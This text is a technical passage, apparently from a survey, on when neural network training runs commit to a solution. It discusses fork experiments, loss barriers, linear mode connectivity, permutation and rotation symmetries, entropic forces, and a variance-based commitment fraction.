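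Data-order forks also show a gradual change if one measures the height of the error barrier between siblings instead of whether it passes a threshold. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, forked ResNet-20 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15 and tracked the error along the line between the siblings as they trained. They compare the siblings to two hikers who lose each other while descending a mountain in fog, and who can end up with a higher ridge between them if they separate nearer the top. Siblings forked at step 0 had a wide, high barrier between them throughout training. For forks a little later, a lower barrier appeared within 10 to 20 epochs of the split and remained to the end. For forks at epoch 15, the barrier was very small. When a network counts as stable therefore depends partly on the cutoff, such as the two-point threshold that Frankle and colleagues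 used.

A network can move to another basin without getting worse. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) reports an earlier experiment that added Gaussian noise to pruned versions of ResNet-20 partway through training and then trained them to the end. At step 500, the subnetworks withstood noise of 0.5 to 1 times the initialization scale before their final accuracy fell to that of subnetworks reset to step 0. At step 2,000, they withstood noise as large as the initialization scale. That is ten times the size of the perturbation that could still cause a barrier halfway through training in the full network. The pruned networks may differ from the full one, but most likely many of these perturbations moved them to a different basin that was about as good.

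### What changes the date

Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes to the training setup. Altıntaş and colleagues had earlier varied some of the same factors in data-order forks from step 0. Their results agree for most factors but not for batch size or weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

| Change to the recipe | Effect on stability in Kwok and colleagues | Effect on stability in Altıntaş and colleagues |
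|---|---|---|
| Longer warm-up | increases | increases |
| Lower learning rate | no separate test | increases, mainly with Adam |
| Adam instead of SGD | decreases | decreases |
| Fewer layers | increases (with wider layers) | increases |
| Larger batches | increases in the main text, decreases in the appendix | no significant effect |
| Weight decay | decreases in the main text, slightly increases in the appendix | no significant effect |

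The learning rate can have a large effect on the barrier. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained a four-layer version of their linear network with Adam, the barrier on test images was 0.07 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001 and 47.7 points at 0.005. A warm-up probably helps because it keeps the steps small while the network is most sensitive. Altıntaş and colleagues also found that clipping gradients, which limits how far any one batch can move the weights, helped keep siblings connected.

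Of the single changes Kwok and colleagues tested, replacing ResNet-20 with a wider eight-layer network that had a similar number of weights made training the most stable. They suspect that such a network behaves more like the very wide networks whose training is nearly linear. But the network was both wider and shallower, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Combining this network with a warm-up ten times as long made training more stable than either change alone, but pushes at step 0 still caused barriers.

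The evidence on batch size is too inconsistent to support a conclusion. Kwok and colleagues contradict themselves, and their large-batch runs are harder to compare because they took 10,000 steps instead of 25,000. They and *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* cite Altıntaş and colleagues for the claim that large batches make training more stable. Altıntaş and colleagues do report some support for this. In a two-layer linear network trained with Adam at a high learning rate, the barrier was 1.30 points with batches of 1,024 images and 0.11 with batches of 30,000. But their appendix lists batch size, weight decay and momentum among the factors that made no significant difference.

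### Whether early training is chaotic

Kwok and colleagues call the early sensitivity a butterfly effect, after the idea that a butterfly's wingbeat could alter the weather weeks later. In the theory of chaos, this usually means that small differences grow exponentially. A simple approximation shows how this could happen in training. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between two siblings' weights at step $t$. If they follow gradient descent on the same batches and $\delta_t$ is small, then

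$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the matrix $H_t$ describes how the loss surface curves in each direction. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta h$. The difference shrinks if $h$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$. It grows if the surface curves downward ($h$ is negative) or if it curves upward too sharply for the step size ($h$ is above $2/\eta$). A difference that grows by 1% per step would be about 20,000 times larger after 1,000 steps.

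This approximation did not hold throughout training in Kwok and colleagues' experiments. If it had, the distance between siblings would have grown exponentially and remained proportional to the original push. Instead, the distance and the barrier both grew over training, but not exponentially, and the curves for pushes of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. So training is highly sensitive to its starting weights, but its divergence over a whole run does not follow the simplest model of chaos.

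Exponential growth does occur in some settings. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, measured it with a version of the Lyapunov exponent, a standard measure of chaos. They made $M$ slightly altered copies of a network and tracked the distance $d_j(t)$ of each copy $j$ from the original. The exponent is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\ln\frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} d_j(\tau)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} d_j(0)}$$

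where $\tau$ is the time at which the distance stops growing because the copies are already about as far apart as they can get. A positive value means that the copies separated exponentially on average. Their network had just 83 parameters and classified iris flowers. It showed hints of regular or chaotic behaviour depending on the learning rate.

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, applied the same measure to a network with 64 hidden neurons on MNIST. They used the full training set at every step, which removes SGD noise. At small learning rates, the distance did not grow exponentially from any starting point. At a learning rate of 10, far above the usual range, it grew exponentially for about 30 epochs and then levelled off. The average exponent was about 0.68, so the distance roughly doubled every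 epoch. The network reached 90% test accuracy fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, near the point where almost every starting point had become sensitive to a tiny change in the weights. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) likewise reports that in a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the final loss depends on the initial weights in a fractal pattern.

These findings may be compatible with those for ResNet-20. When each step uses the full training set, 30 epochs are only 30 steps, and such a short burst of exponential growth would be easy to miss in a run of 25,000 steps. But the experiments used very different learning rates, and no one seems to have shown that such a burst explains why ResNet-20 is so sensitive at the start, so it is safer to call early training extremely sensitive than chaotic.

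### A language model version

Liu, Xie and colleagues applied this design to language models in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026). They trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps. At various checkpoints, they copied the model, changed the copy's weights by about one part in 100,000, and trained both versions on the same batches. When they made the change at step 2,000, the two versions disagreed 200 steps later about the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) in 35.7% of cases and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. In a sample of 200 questions about everyday physical situations, 28 answers changed, but accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of the 200 answers.

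The average loss barely differed between the copies. Liu and colleagues explain that many of the changed predictions were near-ties, where a slight change in the scores can put a different token first. Such changes do not show that the copies generalize differently, just as disagreements between siblings about ambiguous pictures do not.

They also perturbed the running averages that Adam keeps of past gradients, without changing the weights. This had about as much effect as perturbing the weights, so a checkpoint's sensitivity depends on the optimizer's state as well as on the network.

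The learning rate fell between steps 2,000 and 4,000, so the later checkpoint may have seemed stable mainly because training was taking smaller steps, rather than because the model's solution had become fixed. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate correlated at 0.98 with how different the copies' optimizer steps had become after 200 steps of training, while the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues propose correlated at only 0.64. They also compared checkpoints from different runs at the same step, with nearly the same learning rate and similar loss, and found almost no difference between those with high and low scores. They followed the copies for at most 2,000 steps and did not measure barriers, so the experiment can't date when the model's basin became fixed.

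## What a loss barrier can and cannot show

Most of the dates in the experiments so far depend on inferring that siblings have found different solutions if there is a barrier between them, and the same solution if there isn't. Either inference can be wrong, because two networks that compute exactly the same function can have a high barrier between them, and two networks with no barrier can still differ in ways that matter.

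### The same function with its neurons in a different order

Two neurons are enough to produce a misleading barrier. Take a network that receives a number $x$ and outputs

$$f(x) = \max(0, w_1 x) + \max(0, w_2 x)$$

With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, the output is the absolute value of $x$. If we swap the two neurons, so that $w_1 = -1$ and $w_2 = 1$, the output is the same. But halfway between these two settings, both weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. If the task is to compute absolute values, the network is perfect at both settings but wrong at the midpoint for every nonzero input.

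The same thing happens in larger networks. Suppose a layer has weights $W$ and biases $b$, and the next layer has weights $V$. For any reordering $P$ of the first layer's neurons, the replacements

$$W \to PW, \qquad b \to Pb, \qquad V \to VP^{\top}$$

leave the output unchanged, because the next layer undoes the reordering. According to Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, ResNet-50 has about $10^{55{,}109}$ such reorderings, and chance determines which one a training run ends in.

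Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that this accounts for most barriers. They proposed that if a network is wide enough, most of the solutions that SGD finds have no barrier between them once their neurons are suitably reordered. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates weaker and stronger versions of the conjecture. In the weak version, each pair of networks may need its own reordering. In a stronger one, reordering each network once removes the barriers between all pairs. Only the stronger version would put all these solutions in a single basin.

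Testing the conjecture requires finding the right order among an enormous number of candidates. Weight matching, the fastest method Ainsworth and colleagues propose, works as follows.

1. Take two trained networks, A and B.
2. Pick a layer of B. Keep the order of the other layers fixed, and find the order of this layer's neurons that brings B's weights closest to A's.
3. Do the same for the other layers, and repeat until nothing changes.

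A computer can solve step 2 exactly and quickly. But finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard, meaning no efficient exact method is known, so the procedure may miss the best answer. The procedure needs no data and usually takes seconds or minutes. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried a method that matches neurons by their responses to the training data, and a much slower one that searches for the order with the lowest loss at the midpoint.

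Ainsworth and colleagues applied these methods to networks trained independently from different initial weights. On MNIST, all three removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for ResNet-20 only when the network was wider than usual. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%. Making a network wider may not always lower the barrier. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu found that in two-layer networks the barrier left after reordering can fall, rise and fall again as width increases. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. SGD did not find these solutions, so they don't contradict the conjecture, but they show that it depends on which solutions SGD tends to find.

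Some of the barrier that remains after matching is a side effect of averaging. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues call the problem variance collapse in *REPAIR* (2022). Suppose the input to a first-layer neuron has variance $s^2$ in each of two networks, and its values in the two networks have correlation $\rho$. In the network halfway between them, the variance is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,s^2$$

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes a quarter of the variance after one layer. The variance keeps shrinking with depth, until neurons in the deepest layers respond almost identically to every input. Jordan and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the signals in the averaged networks, which reduced the barriers left after matching by 60% to 100%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the reduction was 74%. The rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line, so the barrier on that line is still real.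 But its height partly reflects the variance lost through averaging, not only how much the two networks differ.

### Reordering does not connect forked siblings

Siblings could differ only in the order of their neurons. Earlier work gave some reason to suspect this, because it found that the reorderings that align two networks are least stable early in training, when forks are also most sensitive. Kwok and colleagues therefore applied weight matching and activation matching to the siblings from their experiments with small pushes. The barriers remained, so they concluded that the siblings had probably learned different functions.

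They acknowledge that a better search might find a reordering that works. A barrier that remains after matching is weak evidence by itself that no such reordering exists, since weight matching also failed to connect independently trained ResNet-20s of ordinary width. Their argument relies on the fact that matching usually lowers the barrier between independent runs at least somewhat, but made no difference for siblings.

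This may be because siblings start with their neurons in the same order. Ainsworth and colleagues cite another group's finding that a reordering found at the end of training can already connect two networks at initialization. If the initial weights largely determine the order, siblings share those weights, so their neurons would stay in roughly the same order and matching would have little to correct. The evidence from siblings is mixed. Matching moved more neurons when two ResNet siblings were further apart, but the relationship was weak.

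Kwok and colleagues also used a measure that the order of the neurons cannot affect. They fed the same 1,000 inputs to both siblings and recorded the outputs of the last block before the final layer. If $X$ holds one sibling's outputs, with a row for each input, then $K_X = XX^{\top}$ records how similar the responses to each pair of inputs are. Reordering or rotating the columns of $X$ leaves $K_X$ unchanged. After centring both matrices, one can measure the angle between them:

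$$\theta = \arccos\frac{\langle K_X, K_Y\rangle}{\lVert K_X\rVert\,\lVert K_Y\rVert}$$

Angular CKA compares two representations by an angle, which is 0 when they have the same structure and $\pi/2$ when they are unrelated.

The angle was larger after earlier and stronger pushes, and it rose with the barrier. Averaging the outputs of two ResNet siblings also improved accuracy more when the angle was larger. Averaging two reordered copies of one network would not improve accuracy, because their outputs would be identical. The improvement is therefore better evidence of a functional difference than the failed matching, which depends on a search that might have missed a match. The link between angle and accuracy gain did not hold for vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

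### Symmetries that matching misses

Other changes besides reordering also preserve a network's function. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer reads from a running list of numbers and adds to it. Once the normalization layers are suitably rewritten, one can rotate the coordinates of this list throughout the network without changing the output, as long as every layer is adjusted to compensate. The attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, have further symmetries. These changes are continuous, so there are infinitely many of them.

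Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used these symmetries to align pairs of independently trained models. They began with weight matching, then adjusted the continuous symmetries of both models by gradient descent to lower the loss at random points on the line between them. Neither step changes the function that either model computes. The barriers below are in units of loss, for a vision transformer (ViT-L) tested on ImageNet and three sizes of the Pythia language model tested on Wikipedia text.

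| Model | Original weights | After weight matching | After learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

Weight matching barely reduced the barriers, but function-preserving changes removed about 90% or more of each one. So if weight matching fails to remove a barrier between two transformers, that is weak evidence that they differ in function. Kwok and colleagues also forked fine-tuning runs of transformers, and there the matching left every neuron in place. Their argument is stronger for ResNets, because the nonlinearity acts on each channel separately, which rules out most rotations.

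Learned alignment does not always work so well. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for the similarly sized OLMo-7B. Li and Shen suggest that the training data, initialization or optimization may matter as well as scale. No one seems to have tried their method on forked siblings. Even if it removed the barrier, the siblings could still behave differently, because the method is designed to find a low-loss line between them, not to make their behavior match.

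Mixture-of-experts models have another kind of symmetry. They contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes to the output for a given input. Reordering the experts along with their gate weights doesn't change the model's output. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, proved that, under some technical conditions, the gate's only other symmetry is adding the same amount to every expert's score. This doesn't affect the barrier. They therefore matched the experts first and then the neurons within each matched pair.

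Matching the experts and the neurons inside them produced low-loss lines between models, in both image classifiers and language models. With four experts there are 24 possible orders, and a bad one could leave the barrier almost as high as with no matching, even when the neurons were matched. In tests on CIFAR images, the order the method chose ranked, on average, between second and fifth best. But in the main experiments, Tran and colleagues replaced part of one layer of a transformer with a new mixture of experts and trained only that part, using different random seeds. The models shared all their other weights, which made them easier to connect than fully independent ones.

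### Curved paths around a barrier

Even a barrier that no symmetry can remove does not mean that two solutions are isolated from each other. Consider the loss

$$L(x,y) = (x^2 + y^2 - 1)^2$$

The points $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ both have zero loss, and the midpoint of the straight line between them has a loss of 1. But the loss is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1, so following the circle leads from one point to the other without any increase in loss.

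The curved low-loss paths mentioned earlier are similar routes in real networks. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) cites examples from as early as 2017. One way to find such a path is to place a few networks along the straight line and link them with imaginary springs. The computer then moves each network at right angles to the path to lower its loss, and adds more networks wherever the loss between neighbours is still high.

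*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found low-loss paths between separately trained copies of the language model GPT-2, even though the straight line between them had a large barrier. Some of these paths joined a model trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, to one trained with Muon, a newer optimizer that tends to produce a different pattern of weights. Small networks don't always have such paths. Zhang and colleagues constructed a narrow two-layer network in which AdamW and Muon reach perfect solutions, but the loss rises along every path between them.

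A barrier between two siblings at the end of training therefore shows only where training went. In most cases a low-loss route between them probably exists, but training did not follow it in the time available. Siblings can even come back together, as some of the heavily pruned VGG-16 networks did. We can tell that a basin has become fixed when siblings from later forks reliably end up connected, but we can't tell this from the height of the barrier between earlier siblings.

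### How noise can separate solutions without a loss barrier

Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that noise keeps training from drifting along low-loss routes, even if such routes are common. In their account, noise pushes a network away from the narrow parts of a valley, even if the valley floor is level. A zero barrier between two networks therefore may not show that they share a single solution.

They illustrate this with a loss that has only two variables:

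$$V(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(y)\,x^2, \qquad g(y) > 0$$

The line $x = 0$ is the floor of a valley, and the loss there is zero for every $y$. The function $g(y)$ sets how sharply the walls curve upward. Without noise, a network that reached the floor would stay where it landed. With random noise $\xi$ of strength $T$, the two variables follow

$$\dot{x} = -g(y)\,x + \xi_x, \qquad \dot{y} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,g'(y)\,x^2 + \xi_y$$

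Suppose $x$ moves much faster than $y$. Then $x$ has time to settle into a steady jitter around the floor before $y$ changes much. For this kind of noise, the jitter has a normal distribution with variance $T/g(y)$. Replacing $x^2$ with that average gives

$$\dot{y} = -\frac{T}{2}\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)} + \xi_y = -\frac{d}{dy}\left[\frac{T}{2}\ln g(y)\right] + \xi_y$$

So $y$ moves as if it were on a landscape of height $\frac{T}{2}\ln g(y)$, although the real floor is flat. (Di Carlo and colleagues give this effective potential as $T \ln g(y)$ because they drop a factor of ½ when they differentiate $V$, but this does not affect their argument.) The landscape slopes down away from the sharply curved stretches, and it is flat if there is no noise. Di Carlo and colleagues call the resulting force entropic, and they call a sharply curved stretch between two gentler ones an entropic barrier.

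In the long run, the chance of finding the system near a given $y$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{g(y)}$. If the curvature is four times as high in the middle of the valley as at the ends, the system is half as likely to be near the middle as near an end. This effect is mild, but a neural network's valley can narrow in many directions. If 100 independent directions all behaved this way, the factor would be $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$, so the barrier can make a crossing extremely unlikely, though still possible.

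Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in real networks. They trained several Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights and found curved low-loss paths between them. The loss along these paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature of the loss rose sharply away from the ends. They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, moving them back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even where this slightly increased the loss. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the theory predicts, since both make SGD noisier.

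The drift is good evidence that the force exists. It is weaker evidence that the force keeps ordinary training in one place, because networks that were not confined to the path moved off it in other directions.

### Curvature between siblings at later forks

In the fork experiments described earlier, Di Carlo and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss still rose along the line between siblings at later forks. They measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. To compare the rise in curvature with the rise in loss, they divided the highest value of each along the line by the lowest.

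By this measure, the loss varied more than the curvature for early forks and less for later ones. This held for the two networks described earlier and for a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-100. These results suggest that the loss guides a network into a broad region early in training, and entropic forces then help determine where in that region it settles.

If they are right, the usual fork experiment places commitment too early, because siblings with no loss barrier between them could still be confined to separate parts of one basin. But comparing the ratios can't give an exact later date. Loss and curvature are different quantities, so the point where one ratio overtakes the other has no special meaning. The drift experiment also used curved paths between independently trained networks. No one has yet tested whether noise would stop a late sibling from crossing the much shorter line to the other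 sibling.

### Distance, curvature and single layers

Singh and colleagues give an approximate formula that shows how the distance between siblings and the curvature around them combine to produce a loss barrier. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the siblings' weights, and let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the Hessians at the two ends. Each sibling is at a minimum, so the slope there is zero and only the curvature matters for small movements. Moving halfway from the first sibling toward the second raises the loss by about

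$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right)^{\top} H_1 \left(\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{8}\,\Delta^{\top} H_1 \Delta$$

The same holds from the other end with $H_2$. If both Hessians are close to $H$, the barrier at the midpoint is about $\frac{1}{8}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$. Siblings can be very far apart without a barrier if they differ only in directions where the loss is flat. The formula assumes the siblings are close together, which they are not, but its predictions for ResNet-20 were roughly the right size.

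This explains why distance alone is a poor guide. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and siblings ended about 39 units apart with a barrier of 0.00. Greater distance went with higher barriers across their image classifiers trained from random weights, but distance and barrier height had little or no relationship in their fine-tuned language models.

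The direction of the difference is more informative. Singh and colleagues measured the angle between ResNet-20 siblings from the fork point and from the origin of weight space. Both angles were larger for earlier forks. They also compared the direction from one sibling to the other during training with its final direction, and found that it settled faster after an early fork than after a later one. This fits their comparison with hikers separated by a ridge.

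Experimenters can also test which part of a network causes a barrier. To measure a layer-wise barrier, they average the siblings' weights in one layer and take all the other layers from one sibling. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which single layers were connected even though the whole networks were not. This can happen because their full expression, $\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$, includes a term for each layer by itself and a term for each pair of layers, and a layer-wise test leaves out the pairs. A barrier can therefore come from averaging several layers together, even if averaging any one of them alone would not cause it. Testing siblings one layer at a time would tend to give an earlier date for commitment than testing the whole network.

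### Choosing a yardstick

By any given measure, commitment happens at the fork point after which sibling runs no longer differ. Measures that detect more kinds of difference usually give a later date. The table compares five measures, with the loss barrier as the reference point.

| Yardstick | What it detects | What it can miss or confuse | Date compared with the loss barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
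| Loss barrier | A rise in loss on the straight line between siblings | Can be high between copies of one function, and zero between networks that classify some examples differently | Reference point (about 3% of training for ResNet-20 with SGD noise) |
| Weight distance | Any difference in the weights | Counts flat directions and reordered neurons as differences | Later, since siblings remain apart well after the barrier is gone |
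| Representation similarity (angular CKA) | Differences in how the network's internal responses to inputs are organized | Ignores neuron order, but similar representations do not guarantee a shared basin | Later, since siblings with no barrier still have a nonzero angle |
| Disagreement on test examples | Differences in the answers themselves | Counts near-ties and ambiguous pictures along with differences in strategy | Later, since Fort and colleagues' function distance is above zero when the barrier vanishes |
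| Curvature along the line | Narrow stretches that noise may keep siblings from crossing | Does not show that siblings behave differently, or that they could never cross | Later, though no exact date is available |

None of these metrics directly measures a network's generalization strategy, because that requires a diagnostic set. However, Di Carlo and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuned networks in the same basin tend to generalize in similar ways.

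## Mathematical models of how an outcome becomes fixed

Forking a training run can show when chance stops affecting the outcome, but not why. One possible reason is that training passes unstable points, where small differences between copies grow until later noise can no longer reverse them. Theorists have proved that simplified networks pass such points early in training. But training can also shrink differences between copies, in which case even the initial weights eventually stop affecting the outcome.

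### A model with one variable

Picture a ball near the top of a ridge between two valleys, which stand for two solutions. Let $x$ be its position across the ridge, with $x = 0$ at the top. A simple equation for its movement is

$$dx = \lambda x\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The term $\lambda x\,dt$ moves the ball away from the top, and moves it faster the further it has gone. The term $\sigma\,dW$ adds random kicks of strength $\sigma$, which represent SGD noise. The model is only an illustration, since a real network has many thousands of weights and the strength of its noise changes during training. The model also leaves out the entropic force described earlier, which can move a network along a level valley floor.

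Suppose we fork a child at position $x$. After a time $t$ it has reached

$$x(t) = e^{\lambda t}\left(x + \sigma\int_0^t e^{-\lambda s}\,dW_s\right)$$

The factor $e^{\lambda t}$ is positive, so the child is on the positive side whenever the expression in brackets is positive. The integral adds up the random kicks. As $t$ grows, the random part of the bracket settles to a single value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$. The chance that the child ends on the positive side is therefore

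$$P(\text{positive}\mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x\sqrt{2\lambda}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the random part has a standard deviation of 0.071. A child forked at the top of the ridge has a 50% chance of ending on the positive side, and this chance rises to 84% at $x = 0.071$ and 98% at $x = 0.141$. Without further noise, the ball takes only about 0.7 units of time to get from 0.071 to 0.141, so an uncertain outcome can quickly become nearly certain.

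The factor $e^{-\lambda s}$ in the integral gives early noise the most weight. With $\lambda = 1$, a kick at time 3 has 5% of the effect of an equal kick at the start, because the earlier kick has had longer to grow.

But a single ridge cannot explain Kwok and colleagues' experiments with tiny pushes. In the model, siblings with identical noise end in different valleys only if the random part falls in the narrow gap that the push opens between them. For a push of 0.0001 from the top of the ridge, with the numbers above, this happens about once in 1,800 forks. In ResNet-20, however, tiny pushes at step 0 produced large barriers. The comparison is rough because the units differ. But if ridges like this one are responsible, training probably passes a great many of them, in different directions of weight space.

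Physical chemists use the same kind of probability to study reactions. The committor of a molecular state, also called the "commitment probability" (*Information Thermodynamics of the Transition-Path Ensemble*, 2021), is the chance that the molecule reaches the product before it returns to the reactant. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (2024) describes how to estimate it by launching many trajectories from one arrangement of the atoms, with random momenta, and counting the share that reach the product. This is in effect a fork with many children. *An Introduction To Langer's Theory* (2022) derives an S-shaped curve for the committor near a saddle between the two states. The curve has the same form as $\Phi$ and equals one half at the top of the barrier.

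Two cautions from chemistry apply to forking neural networks. First, according to *What Rate Theories Compute* (2026), the state generally has to include the momenta. In the barrier model in *Modern view of activated rate processes* (2026), for example, a particle moving left fast enough will never get far across to the right. An optimizer's running averages of past gradients act much like momentum, so the weights alone may not determine a child's chances of reaching a given solution. Second, *What Rate Theories Compute* notes that a commitment probability gives no timescale. A child with a 98% chance of reaching one solution may still take a long time to get there.

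### The commitment fraction

The formula above applies to one checkpoint. To follow a property through the whole of training, we can ask how much of the variation between finished runs is already settled at step $k$. Let $Y$ be any number that describes a finished network, such as 1 if it has a certain behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let $S_k$ be the complete state of a run at step $k$. The commitment fraction is

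$$C(k) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S_k]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S_k]$ is the average of $Y$ over all the children one could fork from that checkpoint. The numerator measures how much this average differs between parents.

Suppose half of all runs acquire some behaviour, so that $\operatorname{Var}(Y) = 0.25$. At an early checkpoint, half of the parents have children that acquire it 60% of the time, and the other half have children that acquire it 40% of the time. Each rate is 0.1 from the average, so the variance of the rates is 0.01 and $C = 0.01/0.25 = 0.04$. The other 96% of the variance in outcomes is not yet determined, even though the two groups' rates differ by 20 percentage points. If the rates at a later checkpoint are 90% and 10%, their variance is 0.16 and $C = 0.64$.

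The commitment fraction can never fall as $k$ grows. The proof uses the law of total variance, which splits a variance into a part between groups and a part within them. If we group finished runs by their state at step $k$, the law gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S_k]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid S_k)\big]$$

The last term is the average variance among siblings. It can't be negative, so $C(k)$ is at most 1. Now write $m_k$ for $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S_k]$. If we average $m_{k+1}$ over everything that might happen in the next step, we get back $m_k$. Applying the law to $m_{k+1}$ then gives

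$$\operatorname{Var}(m_{k+1}) = \operatorname{Var}(m_k) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(m_{k+1} \mid S_k)\big] \ge \operatorname{Var}(m_k)$$

The argument holds only if the state contains everything that affects later training, including the optimizer's state and, if the recipe uses every example once per epoch, the list of examples left in the current epoch.

$C(k)$ is also the correlation of $Y$ between two siblings, since they share $S_k$ and have independent noise afterward. If chance doesn't affect $Y$, every run gives the same value, so the variance of $Y$ is zero and $C$ is undefined.

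At the last step, $C$ is 1 for every property that varies at all. A high value near the end is therefore uninformative, and only an early rise shows anything. The one-variable model gives a sense of what counts as early. Let $Y$ be the final position $x(T)$, and start every run at $x = 0$. The final position is a weighted sum of all the kicks, and the share of its variance that comes from kicks before time $t$ is

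$$C(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-2\lambda t}}{1 - e^{-2\lambda T}}$$

This formula also works if $\lambda$ is negative, in which case the ridge becomes a valley that pulls the ball back to the middle. If $\lambda$ is zero, the ball drifts at random and $C(t) = t/T$.

| What happens to differences | $C$ after 10% of training | After 50% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They grow ($\lambda T = 5$) | 0.63 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
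| They neither grow nor shrink ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| They shrink ($\lambda T = -5$) | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.37 |

A curve that rises well above the diagonal suggests that training amplifies early differences in that property. It could also mean that the noise weakened during training, for example because the learning rate fell.

Different properties of the same runs can have different curves, even in the one-variable model. When $C$ is 0.5 for the ball's final position, it is only 0.33 for the side of the ridge where the ball ends, because two siblings whose positions have a correlation of 0.5 still end on opposite sides a third of the time. In a network, the curve for accuracy on ordinary images may differ from the curve for the answers on a diagnostic set. If one property becomes fixed early, that is therefore weak evidence about when another does, unless we know how the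 two are related.

### Neurons that turn before they grow

There are also theorems about actual networks, though the networks are simple. Most assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the full training set with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow has no SGD noise, so the data and initial weights determine the whole run.

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, studied networks with one hidden layer,

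$$h(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\, w_j\cdot x)$$

where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $j$ and $a_j$ is its outgoing weight. All the weights start at random values of a small size $\varepsilon$. The output is then close to zero for every input, so the neurons barely affect one another. With squared error and $n$ training examples $(x_k, y_k)$, each neuron moves according to

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} \approx a_j D(w_j), \qquad D(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k:\; w\cdot x_k > 0} y_k x_k$$

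The vector $D(w)$ adds up the inputs to which the neuron responds, weighted by their labels.

A neuron's direction and size change on different timescales. Since $a_j$ and $w_j$ are both about as small as $\varepsilon$, the neuron can turn through a large angle in a time that hardly depends on $\varepsilon$. Its size grows roughly like $\varepsilon e^{ct}$ for some constant $c$, so it becomes large only after a time of about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/c$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the neurons finish turning while they are still tiny.

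Boursier and Flammarion proved that after a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, nearly every neuron either lies almost exactly along one of a few directions that the data determine, or responds to no training example and never moves again. They cite earlier studies that follow training to its end on particular datasets, and in most of these there are only one or two such directions. The proof assumes that each outgoing weight starts at least as large as the neuron's incoming weights, that the data are not specially arranged, and that a certain function of the neuron's direction has no saddle points. It also requires $\varepsilon$ to be below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the number of neurons.

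*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) illustrates this with 50 neurons and two-dimensional inputs. The active neurons first lined up in two groups. The groups grew only after that, and the loss fell in two sharp drops.

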